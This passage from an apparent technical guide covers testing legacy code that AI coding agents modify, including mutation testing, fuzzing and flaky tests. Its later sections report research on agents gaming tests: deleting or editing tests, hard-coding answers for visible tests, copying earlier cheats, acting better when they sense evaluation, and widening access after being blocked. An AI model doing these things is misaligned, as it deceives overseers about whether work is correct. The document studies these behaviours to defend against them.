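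The model should choose inputs and write the setup code, while an ordinary program runs the old code and stores the results. The model's predictions are still useful if the team keeps them separate. Suppose a model predicts four late fees and a short script compares them with the old function:

```python
predictions = {499: 0, 500: 8, 13337: 200, 13370: 201}

for balance, predicted in predictions.items():
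    recorded = late_fee(balance)
    note = "CHECK" if recorded != predicted else ""
    print(balance, recorded, note)
```

On the old code, the script prints:

```
499 0
500 7 CHECK
13337 200
13370 200 CHECK
```

The tests should store the recorded values, including 7 and 200. Both disagreements have the same cause, so the team only needs to decide whether the fee should drop fractions of a cent. Until then, the tests can include a comment that the behavior may be a fault. The agent should not change the behavior as part of an unrelated task.

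The survey *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023) notes that when a generated test fails on the current program, either the assertion is wrong or the program has a bug. Wrong assertions are much more common. In the experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues, 5,389 tests still failed on the faulty code after the model had used up its attempts, and only 626 of them, about one in nine, had detected the planted fault. A list of disagreements will therefore contain many false alarms. It will also miss every fault the model treats as normal, so a case without a "CHECK" may still be wrong.

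People have to settle these questions, but they can't be expected to find every bad assertion in a large generated suite. *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (Fraser, Staats and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which 97 people tested Java classes containing planted faults, with or without the test generator EvoSuite. The tool greatly increased coverage for some classes, but its users found no more faults than people testing without it.

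EvoSuite had recorded the faulty behavior in its assertions, and its users mostly left them uncorrected. For a class called `Option`, correcting the assertions would have revealed an average of three of the five faults, but users found an average of only 0.38. Their final suites contained an average of 8.5 tests that contradicted the correct version of the class, compared with 1.2 for people who wrote tests by hand. For another class, a configuration error made EvoSuite produce many tests expecting a "class not found" error, and none of the participants noticed.

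Most participants in the first experiment came from a university department, and they had about an hour to work with unfamiliar code. A maintainer who knows the system should do better, but probably not if they have to approve 800 tests in an afternoon. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also concludes that people still need to check generated expectations, even when the model has a written description of the intended behavior.

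It makes sense to spend that attention on a small selection: the disagreements, the tests that expect an error, and those that involve money, access rights or messages to customers. The reviewer should get the question in business terms along with the test code. Someone in accounting may not be able to judge `assert late_fee(13370) == 200`, but can probably find out whether a fee of $2.0055 should appear on the bill as $2.00 or $2.01.

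## Measuring what the tests would catch

A suite of characterization tests can pass on the old code, with every expected value correct, and still miss most of the ways an agent could break the system. Planted faults have got past the test suites of even mature projects such as SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. Before the agent starts work, a team can estimate how much its own suite would miss, and a few simple measurements will usually show where to add tests.

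### Coverage

Line coverage is the share of a program's executable lines that the tests run at least once. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes they run, so an `if` counts twice, once for true and once for false. The two tests recorded for `late_fee`, at $133.37 and $133.70, run two of the three lines in its body (67%) and one of its two branches (50%), because neither balance is exempt.

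Branch coverage is stricter than line coverage when an `if` has no `else`. Suppose a program adds a warning to bills over $1,000. A single test with a $2,000 bill runs every line, but it doesn't run the case where the program should omit the warning.

Neither measure takes account of whether a test checks the result. This test reaches 100% on both:

```python
def test_late_fee():
    exempt = late_fee(499)
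    charged = late_fee(13370)
    assert exempt == 0
```

It calculates the fee on $133.70 and then ignores it, so an agent could double every fee and the test would still pass.

Low coverage is a useful warning because tests can't detect a fault in code they never run, but high coverage is much weaker evidence that tests would catch faults. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) had ten configurations of recent models write tests for 100 small Python classes. Among the suites that ran, coverage was at or near its maximum for every configuration, so it didn't help in choosing between them. The share of planted faults that the suites detected ranged from 90.2% to 96.2%.

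### Mutation score

Mutation testing automates the sabotage that Seemann does by hand. A tool makes one small change to the program, runs the tests, restores the code and moves on to the next change. Each altered version is a mutant, and the tests detect it if at least one of them fails. Here are four possible mutants of `late_fee`:

| Planted fault | Tests at $133.37 and $133.70 | A balance that would detect it |
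| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply by 16 instead of 15 | Both fail | Either of these |
| Round instead of cutting off fractions | Only the second fails | $133.70 |
| Return 1 instead of 0 | Both pass | Anything under $5.00 |
| Change `<` to `<=` | Both pass | Exactly $5.00 |

The mutation score is the number of detected faults divided by the number that a test could detect:

mutation score = detected faults / (all planted faults − equivalent faults)

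An equivalent fault changes the code but not its behavior. For example, if a program charges the larger of two fees, `a` and `b`, changing `a > b` to `a >= b` has no effect, because the comparisons differ only when the fees are equal, and then the charge is the same either way. No test can detect such a change, so counting it as a missed fault would understate how well the tests catch faults that do change behavior.

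Suppose a tool plants 40 faults, of which 4 are equivalent (they don't change the program's behavior), and the tests detect 27. The score is 27/36, or 75%. The nine remaining faults are more useful than the percentage, because each one is an example of damage an agent could do without causing a test to fail.

No program can identify every equivalent fault, so someone has to review the 13 that the tests missed and decide which are equivalent. If nobody has time, the team can leave all 40 faults in the calculation. The result, 27/40 or 67.5%, is a lower bound on the true score.

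The tool has to rerun tests for every fault, so with a suite that takes 12 minutes, 2,000 faults would take 400 hours on one machine. Planting faults only in code near the planned change saves most of that time. If the tool plants 60 faults there and runs only the relevant tests, which take 20 seconds per fault, it finishes in 20 minutes. The area near the change should include the callers and shared data that the team marked before recording. The score doesn't apply to any code the agent later edits outside that area.

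Standard tools may not plant the faults a team should worry about most. Al-Ahmad and colleagues used a tool whose default changes include swapping operators, altering constants and deleting statements. It might replace `//` with `/` in `late_fee`. The weak test at $133.37 detects this change, because the result becomes 200.055 instead of 200, but it still misses rounding errors. Teams should add a few faults of their own, such as rounding errors, and look at the score for each type. An overall score would have hidden the American Express comparison's complete failure on rounding and precision.

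Planted faults can also expose tests that look sound but can't fail. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes a test for an air traffic simulator in which aircraft circle a fixed point. One planted fault lowered the aircraft's speed and made the circuit 24% narrower. The test allowed an error of only 6% but passed because it calculated the expected width by calling the simulator's own function with the same wrong speed. Replacing such calculated values with ones fixed outside the code raised the share of faults detected from 26% to 46%, without any new assertions.

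This is a subtler version of the late-fee test that compares the function with itself. Canedo's measurements come from one system by one author, but the remedy takes very little work. A characterization test should store the recorded result as a plain number or file and never recalculate it with the code under test.

### Whether the score predicts real faults

Planted faults are useful only if tests that detect them also tend to detect real ones. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examined this using 318 Java methods that had once contained real bugs. Eleven models from 2025, some in two settings, wrote about 101,000 tests. In the main comparison, the models worked from the repaired code, and a suite counted as detecting the bug if at least one test passed on the repaired version and failed on the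 buggy one. Characterization tests similarly need to pass on working code and fail if an agent breaks it.

Models whose tests had higher mutation scores also detected more of the real bugs. The correlation across the 13 model settings was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Branch coverage correlated just as strongly with bug detection and takes far less computation to measure. Producing more tests made little difference to detection.

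But when Zhao and colleagues compared samples of methods tested by the same model, the correlation between mutation score and bug detection was weak (below 0.4) for every model. This comparison is closer to the situation of a team with a single test suite, so a score of 80% for the billing code and 70% for the tax code is not good evidence that the billing tests would catch more real mistakes. Some bugs are harder to detect than others, so improving the tests for a particular method may still be worthwhile despite the weak correlation.

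A fixed pass mark, such as 80%, is hard to justify. A team can use the score to choose a model for writing tests, then use the undetected faults to decide which tests to add.

### Meta's tests for undetected faults

Meta has automated this second use. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system that starts with a type of failure the company wants to prevent, in this case privacy violations:

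1. A language model reads about an earlier privacy bug and plants a similar fault in a class.
2. The system keeps the fault if the program still builds and all existing tests pass.
3. The model judges whether the fault is equivalent.
4. If not, the model writes a test that should pass on the original code and fail on the faulty version.
5. The system runs the test on both versions and keeps it only if it does so reliably.

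In late 2024, Meta ran the system on 10,795 classes from its Android apps and other products. The system planted 9,095 faults that the existing tests missed, classified 4,660 of them as worth pursuing, and produced 571 tests. In trials at WhatsApp and Messenger, engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed, although they considered only 36% relevant to privacy.

Nearly half of the tests (277) added no line coverage. Each detected a fault that every earlier test had missed, in lines that existing tests already ran. A team that accepted new tests only when they raised coverage would have rejected them.

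The model found only 47% of the equivalent faults at first. It often planted a "fault" that was only a comment announcing a bug, then took the comment as evidence that the behavior had changed. Removing the added comments and discarding versions identical to the original code raised the figure to 96%. Reviewers never had to deal with equivalent faults, because the system proposed only tests that had failed on the faulty version.

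A test written for possible future faults may take a long time to catch one. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate that such tests fail on roughly 1% of code changes. They also tried writing tests for a particular change. A model infers what the change is meant to do, lists ways it could go wrong, plants those faults in the *old* code and writes tests that detect them. The system then runs the tests on the new code.

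This produced at least one failing test for 7.9% of changes, compared with 1.6% for mutation-guided tests written without knowledge of the change. Most of these failures probably came from intended effects of the changes. Meta asked engineers about 41 of them, and 8 were real bugs, including 4 that would have caused serious failures. Meta had already flagged the changes as risky, so the yield would probably be lower for ordinary ones.

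For a legacy system, this suggests giving the test writer a description of the planned change along with the old code. The expected results still come from the old program, but the test writer can choose inputs that target what is likely to break.

### How many random inputs are enough

Suppose a change alters the result for a fraction *p* of all inputs. One random input misses the change with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent random inputs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

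A change to how the late fee is rounded alters the fee for about half of all balances, so five random tests would miss it about 3% of the time (0.5^5). Exempting a balance of exactly $5.00 alters the fee for one balance in 100,000. A thousand random tests would catch that change about 1% of the time. The team would need about 300,000 random tests for a 95% chance of catching it, whereas one boundary test at $5.00 is enough.

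The same formula gives a rough upper limit on the share of inputs a change could alter even though *n* random tests have all passed. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*. After 1,000 passes, a team can say with 95% confidence that the change alters fewer than about 0.3% of inputs. If it altered more, at least one test would fail at least 95% of the time. For a company that sends a million bills a month, 0.3% could mean 3,000 wrong bills.

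The calculation assumes that the test inputs resemble the ones the system will receive. Real balances are not spread evenly between zero and $1,000. If the company sells a $5.00 monthly plan, perhaps 2% of overdue balances are exactly $5.00, and a random sample of 200 real balances would find the change to the exemption about 98% of the time. But a sample drawn from last month's records can't represent year-end cases.

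The inputs must also be independent, because a thousand bills from the same 20 customers contain much less information than a thousand from different customers. And each test has to check the result that changed.

When a test fails, the agent edits the code and reruns the same tests until they pass. By then, the agent has fitted the code to those inputs, so 1,000 passes no longer give the 3/*n* limit. The team needs a fresh random sample after the agent's last edit, with expected results from the old program.

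### Differential fuzzing

Differential fuzzing runs the old and new code on many generated inputs and reports any input for which their results differ.

The difficult part is generating valid inputs. A binary search, for example, works only on a sorted list, and random data is rarely sorted. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) describes a tool in which a language model writes a small program that turns random bytes into valid inputs. The tool tries this program on 100 random byte sequences and returns any errors to the model, which has three attempts to get it right. A fuzzer then varies the bytes, guided by which parts of either version of the code they reach. By default, it stops after 1,000 different inputs or 60 seconds.

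Dristi and Dwyer tested the tool on 500 pairs of short Python and Java programs. It identified every pair in which a single planted fault had changed the behavior. Where people or a model had written the second program separately, it identified 92% of the pairs that differed. Three language models that judged these pairs by reading the code identified only 51% to 82%. The tool reports a difference only after running both programs and getting different results, whereas some of the examples the models gave produced the same results in both programs.

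An earlier study, *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026), shows how much ordinary tests can miss. Dristi and Dwyer asked six older models, including GPT-4o, to simplify or speed up short Python programs. The prompts told the models to return the original code if they couldn't change it safely. Each comparison of an original program with its refactored version used 1,000 or 2,000 inputs.

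Of the 3,538 rewritten programs in the analysis, 933 (26%) behaved differently from the original on at least one input. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for the worst model. Of the 933, 202 (about 22%) had passed the existing tests, so at least 7% of the rewrites that passed their tests had changed the program's behavior.

Having more tests didn't obviously help. One collection averaged 3 tests per program and another averaged 21, but the tests in both missed about 22% of the changed programs. The second collection's programs were longer, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes, and these programs were far simpler than a legacy system.

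*Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* points out that a fuzzing run that finds no difference is weaker evidence. The 3/*n* limit doesn't apply, because the fuzzer selects inputs for the code they reach instead of sampling them at random. DIFUZZI also compares only returned values and printed output, so it wouldn't detect an agent's edit that stopped releasing the stock reserved for canceled orders. It also counts two failures as agreement, even if the old program rejected a payment and the new one crashed.

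In a larger project, it can be hard to write a test that reaches the changed code. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) traces which public functions lead to that code and gives a model this information. After each round, it also gives the model the changed lines that its tests haven't reached. The tests exposed a difference between the old and new versions in 78.2% of 463 pull requests from four Python projects.

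Aiming the tests mattered more than writing many of them. On 439 of these pull requests, Hu and colleagues' aimed tests found differences in 350, while a simpler generator found them in 277 despite writing 4.45 times as many tests. On a one-line change to the Keras machine-learning library, all of the simpler generator's tests failed because they didn't import the code correctly. Per pull request, the aimed tests cost about four cents and took 16 minutes.

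Most differences are intentional, since most pull requests are meant to change something. Hu and colleagues examined 70 pull requests in which only their method had found a difference. A language model flagged seven as possible regressions, and manual inspection confirmed five. Developers had already found and fixed two of the five independently.

### Tests that fail at random

Flaky tests become a problem in a large suite even if each one rarely fails. If each of 800 tests fails independently once in 1,000 runs, about 55% of complete runs will contain at least one false failure (1 − 0.999^800). An agent that treats such a failure as real may change correct code. Flaky tests can also inflate the mutation score, because the tool counts a random failure as a detected fault.

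Generated tests need particular care. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) summarizes a study of more than 6,000 Java and Python projects in which researchers ran each generated test 200 times. Automated generators produced flaky tests more often than developers did, frequently because the tests relied on random values or on behavior the program doesn't guarantee.

*On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (Berndt, Bach and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when two older models wrote tests for four database systems. Fewer than 1% of the passing tests in each system were flaky. Of the 115 flaky tests, 72 (63%) relied on results coming back in an order the database didn't guarantee.

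The models also copied flakiness from their examples. When Berndt and colleagues added a check that failed half the time to existing tests, the models reproduced it in about two-thirds of the new tests for SAP HANA and half of those for MySQL. A team should repair its flaky tests before giving them to a model as examples.

The sampling formula also shows how many repeat runs on unchanged code a team needs to find flaky tests. Thirty runs have about a 99% chance of revealing a test that fails 15% of the time, but only a 3% chance of revealing one that fails once in 1,000 runs. A team would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding the rarer failure.

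These figures assume that runs are independent, which is often untrue. A test that fails only on the last day of the month will pass 3,000 times in a row on the 12th, which is another reason to spread runs over different days.

### Timing, load and security

Some behavior is never measured because the tests don't record it. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (2026) counts timing, synchronization and effects on other systems, along with outputs and errors, as behavior that a refactoring should preserve. Most characterization tests check outputs, some check errors and stored data, and very few check timing.

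An agent might change a nightly billing run so that it queries the database once for each customer instead of once for all of them. The bills would be identical, and a test with three customers would still finish almost instantly, but with 200,000 customers the run might not finish by morning. A test that records running time will often be flaky, because the time depends on the machine. Recording the number of queries is more reliable, and a separate test with realistic volumes can check the total time.

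Most tests also miss faults that appear only under load, because they send one request at a time. Suppose the old code locks an account while it processes a payment, and the agent removes the lock because it appears to do nothing. Every ordinary test will still pass, but two payments that arrive together may both spend the same balance. Load tests can catch some of these errors, but a fault that depends on exact timing may not appear in a given run. It is safer to have a person review any edit that touches locks or transactions.

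Security faults are easy to miss because legitimate users often get the same results with or without them. If every recorded test logs in as an administrator, an agent can delete a permission check without making any of them fail. The team should also record requests that the system refuses, such as an ordinary employee's attempt to open the payroll. It can then delete the permission check on purpose and confirm that a test fails.

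If the old system let any employee open the payroll, tests recorded from it would preserve that fault like any other. The expected results of security tests should therefore come from the organization's access rules, even when all other expected results come from the old system.

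## When agents tamper with tests, and what restrains them

Coverage and mutation scores describe the tests as the team recorded them, but a coding agent can usually edit every file in a project, including those tests. It often keeps working until the tests pass. Test tampering means making tests pass by changing, skipping, deleting or evading them instead of doing the task. Researchers usually discuss it as a form of reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting weaknesses in the grading.

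An agent can tamper with tests in several ways:

- It can edit, skip or delete them.
- It can tailor the code to known tests, so that the program gives the right results for the tested inputs but not for others.
- It can interfere with the judging, so that the testing tool reports a pass for code that failed.

Suppose an agent's tidier version of `late_fee` fails the test that expects a $2.00 fee on a balance of $133.70. If the agent changes the expected value to $2.01, the reviewer can at least see that edit in the pull request. If it instead adds a special case to the code for that balance, the suite passes with no change to the test file, but the fee still changes on about half of all other balances.

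The same edit to the test can also be legitimate. If the team asked the agent to round the fee, the expected value has to change, and all that remains to be decided is who may change it.

Agents also tamper with tests outside experiments. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, describes agents that reasoned they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly did so.

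### Why training can encourage it

Developers train many coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a programming task, a program runs tests on the result, and if they pass, the training makes the model more likely to act the same way again. If the reward depends only on the final test result, an attempt that passes by tampering with the tests gets the same reward as one that solves the problem.

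*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen models, describes an automated review of one model's training attempts. The review flagged behavior that could lead to a pass without a proper solution, so some flagged attempts may have been legitimate.

| Behavior | Share of attempts | Share of these that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Tailoring code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
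| Tampering with the test setup | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Tampering with tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Attempts that involved tampering passed less often than average, perhaps because the model tampered mostly when it was stuck. The Qwen team had also closed some of the easiest shortcuts. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed most often, so training would have rewarded retrieval most reliably.

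The team then filtered out tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests and monitored the model's actions during training. On three versions of a standard coding benchmark, the share of tasks the model passed by taking shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. This suggests that preventing tampering during training doesn't have to make a model less capable.

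In a more direct experiment, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) trained four fairly small open-weight models on programming problems and rewarded any solution that a deliberately weak test setup recorded as a pass. When the instructions described the setup's weaknesses, the recorded pass rate rose, but the pass rate under a stricter check stayed near zero. Instructions not to exploit the weaknesses delayed and reduced the tampering but didn't prevent it. Tampering also emerged when the models had learned about the weaknesses only from documents earlier in training, not from the instructions.

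Hu and colleagues designed the setup to be exploitable, so the experiment shows that training can teach tampering, but not how often commercial training does. Developers have found some tampering in their own models, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says that during training the model sometimes deleted failing tests instead of fixing the underlying problem.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

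A passing test run doesn't show whether the agent tampered with the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes violations detectable by changing the tests of existing tasks so that they contradict the written specification. An agent that follows the specification must fail these tests, so every pass means the agent violated the specification.

Zhong and colleagues used 103 short programming puzzles and 349 realistic tasks that involved fixing open-source projects. Each task had two variants. In the "one-off" variant, a language model changed one expected result, so a function that should return 4 had to return 5. In the "conflicting" variant, the model kept the correct check and added a contradictory one, so the same call had to return both 4 and 5. For the realistic tasks, they confirmed that the altered tests failed on both the original code and the developers'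 own fix.

The agents could read and edit the tests and could submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. Their instructions were to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the realistic tasks in the one-off variant and 54% in the conflicting variant, where Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Pass rates were much lower on the puzzles, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off ones. More capable models generally had higher violation rates, although the newer Claude models had lower rates than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

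Agents violated their instructions more often on tasks whose original versions were easy, possibly because even a shortcut requires some understanding of the code.

On the conflicting realistic tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests (over 79% of their violations), while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods, including code tailored to the tests. File protection alone would therefore have restrained some models far more than others.

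An agent can violate its instructions without trying to deceive anyone. In a one-off task, it might conclude that the specification is out of date and implement what the test requires, a mistake a human programmer could also make. That explanation doesn't work for the conflicting tasks, where no sensible program could satisfy both checks.

These models are now old, but the situation is very relevant to characterization tests, because a team that freezes its tests can easily create an impossible task by accident. Suppose a team asks an agent to round late fees to the nearest cent and also forbids it to change the recorded tests. The test at $133.70 expects the old fee, so no honest edit can satisfy both the request and the test.

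### What restrained the agents

Zhong and colleagues tried several restraints on these tasks. Stricter instructions greatly reduced violations on the puzzles. The loosest instructions were to make all tests pass and not modify them. The strictest were to stop if a test was flawed, explain why, and not adapt the code to pass it. GPT-5's violation rate on the conflicting puzzles fell from 92% to 1%, and o3's fell from above 85% to 33%.

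Stricter wording had much less effect on the realistic tasks. It lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a larger trial with newer models, also found that instructions reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. It gave 22 models 23 security exercises under three sets of instructions. The cheating was mostly looking up answers, not changing code tests. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned of automatic failure, lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning. Some of the cheating moved from web searches to probing the test environment, so banning one method may push an agent toward another.

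Hiding the tests reduced violations in ImpossibleBench to nearly zero. The few remaining passes came mostly from code general enough to satisfy unexpected tests. But the agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks, presumably because visible tests had given them useful details.

As a compromise, Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only by reversing any edits before scoring. Agents could still read the tests and learn from them. This restored the agents' performance on legitimate tasks and worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests, but it didn't stop agents from tailoring code to the tests they could read.

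Repeated feedback, which agents need for useful work, made the problem slightly worse. Allowing several submissions raised the average success rate across models from 80% to 83% on the original realistic tasks, but also the average violation rate from 33% to 38% on the conflicting tasks.

The most promising restraint was letting the agent stop and ask for human help. Zhong and colleagues told the models to submit a set phrase requesting human intervention if they found an error in the task, which ended the run. On the conflicting realistic tasks, GPT-5's violation rate fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option interfered fairly little with legitimate work. But Claude Opus 4.1's rate barely changed, so a team can't assume that every model will use the option.

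Zhong and colleagues also had two Claude models check the records of the runs for violations. These monitors caught 86% to 89% of the violations on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the realistic tasks, where the stronger monitor, Claude Opus 4, caught 57% to 65%. If agents tampered with tests in 20 out of 1,000 changes, a monitor that caught 42% to 65% of those cases would miss about 7 to 12.

In one case, the task was to stop using some outdated setting names, but the altered test required the program to prefer an old name over its replacement. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did so and justified it as backward compatibility, and the monitor wrongly accepted this explanation. Such a case would be even harder to judge in a legacy system, where backward compatibility is often a good reason for odd code. A monitor therefore needs the exact request and a list of the behavior that the team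 wants to change.

### Newer models

Anthropic runs its own test with impossible coding tasks, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those from ImpossibleBench. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview tampered less than any of its earlier models, both with and without instructions that discouraged it. An unofficial guide to the system card, *Reward Hacking*, gives these rates:

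| Model | No added instructions | Instructions against tampering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

The newer model responded much better to the instructions, but a rate of one in five is still far too high for a team to rely on them.

Some models released later in 2026 did considerably better. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rules in every case when given programming problems with a faulty test. Even when the files included a cheat that the system had already accepted, the model reported the faulty test in all 84 runs.

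It is less clear how far such results apply outside evaluations. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks designed to tempt a model into shortcuts. Fable 5.2 took shortcuts about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But on one task, telling Fable 5.2 that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior lowered its rate from 34% to 7%. The same statement only lowered Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%. As peralice notes, these are tentative results from a few days' work, and the main comparison uses only one task.

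Anthropic's tests give some reason to take the possibility seriously. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the company's analysis of the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, the analysis linked a choice by the model to signs that it was treating the situation as a test. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how this changes the model's behavior.

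A model that behaves better when it detects that it is being evaluated could tamper with tests more often in a company's code than its published rates suggest. Teams therefore need protections that don't depend on the model's good behavior.

### When agents see tampering in earlier work

Agents increasingly build on code that other agents wrote, and they can follow the example of an earlier agent that cheated. Vaid studied this in 17 experiments with six commercial models. Each programming problem contained a faulty test that correct code would fail, and the instructions forbade cheating on it. Agents working in teams could also read a shared record of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected.

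One sentence in the instructions had a large effect even before any agent had cheated. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Many teams probably write something similar when they tell an agent to keep going until all tests pass.

Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated. Hiding the conversation as well as the cheat helped. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, exposure to an accepted cheat made little difference on the next problem (39% cheated, compared with 32% without the exposure).

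Hu and colleagues also found that tampering can pass between agents through shared code. The rates ranged from near zero for GPT-5.5 to 85% for Claude Opus 4.7. Mawer's *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (2026) found no copying in 200 Claude Code runs on a small shop library, some of which contained an approved cheat. Mawer used newer Claude models (Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5), so the result fits Vaid's finding for Claude Opus 5.5. Hu and colleagues used different tasks and forms of tampering, which may explain why their ranking of models differs so much from Vaid's.

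Mawer's agents also left the old cheat in place in all 80 runs in which the code contained it. Before recording behavior, a team should check the old code for special cases written to satisfy a test, since characterization tests would preserve them and later agents may copy them.

### Passing the visible tests without a working system

An agent can also pass every visible test with code that works only in the cases those tests cover. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 30 tasks in which an agent builds a program from a written specification. The programs range from a reader for a common data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

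Each task has two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests, which check one feature at a time. The held-out tests, which it never sees, combine those features without adding any new requirements. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test may do both in one query. The measure is then:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

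A similar mistake in a billing system would be easy to miss. The tests for discounts and late fees might both pass even though a customer with a discount and an overdue balance gets the wrong bill, because the new code applies the two rules in the wrong order.

Across 2,046 runs, nearly all agents did very well on the visible tests, but their results on held-out tests varied widely. Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and held-out results, though even the strongest had one. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points.

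Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000 lines. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so a team can't predict the gap for its own system from a line count.

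Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out test results reward hacking, but that term seems too broad. When they examined the programs, most failures came from features that didn't work together or from missed edge cases, and deliberate exploits were rare. In one typical case, a database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones because the agent had written separate code for each feature.

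The clearest exploit was a "compiler" that had memorized answers for the visible tests. It passed 97% of them and none of the held-out tests. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The system that managed the run kept the memorizing version because it chose versions by their scores on the visible tests. A team that has several agents attempt the same change and picks the one that passes the most visible tests could make the same mistake.

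Letting the agents also see tests that combined features sometimes narrowed the gap. It fell from 35 to 9 points for the database task, but rose by 25 points for the C compiler and barely changed for several other tasks.

The SpecBench agents built new programs, whereas an agent changing a legacy system starts with code whose parts already work together. For a modest edit, the gap may well be smaller. A large rewrite or a migration is closer to the SpecBench tasks, because the agent has to rebuild the connections between features.

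In *EvilGenie* (2025), an earlier benchmark, held-out tests were also worse at detecting deliberate tampering than language models that read the solutions, according to Zhao and colleagues. The benchmark held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents. A held-out test can't distinguish a cheat from an honest mistake, and it misses any cheat that still gives the right answer. But a team that mainly wants to know if the bills are still correct cares more about finding a failure than about the reason for it.

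### Settings for characterization tests

None of these experiments used characterization tests, but their results suggest a fairly simple arrangement. The table shows how each setting affects each kind of tampering.

| Setting | Edited or deleted tests | Code tailored to known tests | Interference with the judging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only test files | Prevents it | No effect | Prevents changes to protected files |
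| Clean copy before the deciding run | Undoes it | No effect | Undoes changes to restored files |
| Separate comparison program | No effect | No effect | Blocks much of it |
| Held-back tests | Keeps some tests out of the agent's reach | Usually exposes it | Little effect |
| A way to stop and ask | Reduces the temptation | Reduces the temptation | Reduces the temptation |

The agent should be able to read and run most of the characterization tests but not change them. This protection should cover everything that can alter a test result, including stored outputs, shared test code, the settings that select which tests run, and the rules for ignoring differences such as timestamps. The agent also needs a separate, writable folder for tests of new features.

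The restriction has to come from outside the agent's workspace, for example from the container or user account in which it runs. If the agent has administrator rights, it may be able to make a read-only file writable again. When Anthropic reviewed the training of Claude Mythos Preview, it found that in about 0.2% of episodes the model had widened its access after something blocked it. In some of these cases, the model recovered information deliberately hidden from it as part of the task, and instructions not to do this didn't always prevent it.

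**A clean copy.** The test run that decides whether to accept a change should take place on a machine the agent can't reach, with the tests from the commit made before the agent started. In a fresh copy of the project, the commands could look like this:

```
git switch --detach origin/agent-change
rm -rf tests/characterization
git checkout recorded-baseline -- tests/characterization
pytest tests/characterization
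```

The first command fetches the agent's version of the code into the working folder. The next two delete the agent's copy of the tests and restore the recorded ones. Without the deletion, any files the agent had added to the test folder would remain. The team needs to restore test settings stored elsewhere in the project in the same way.

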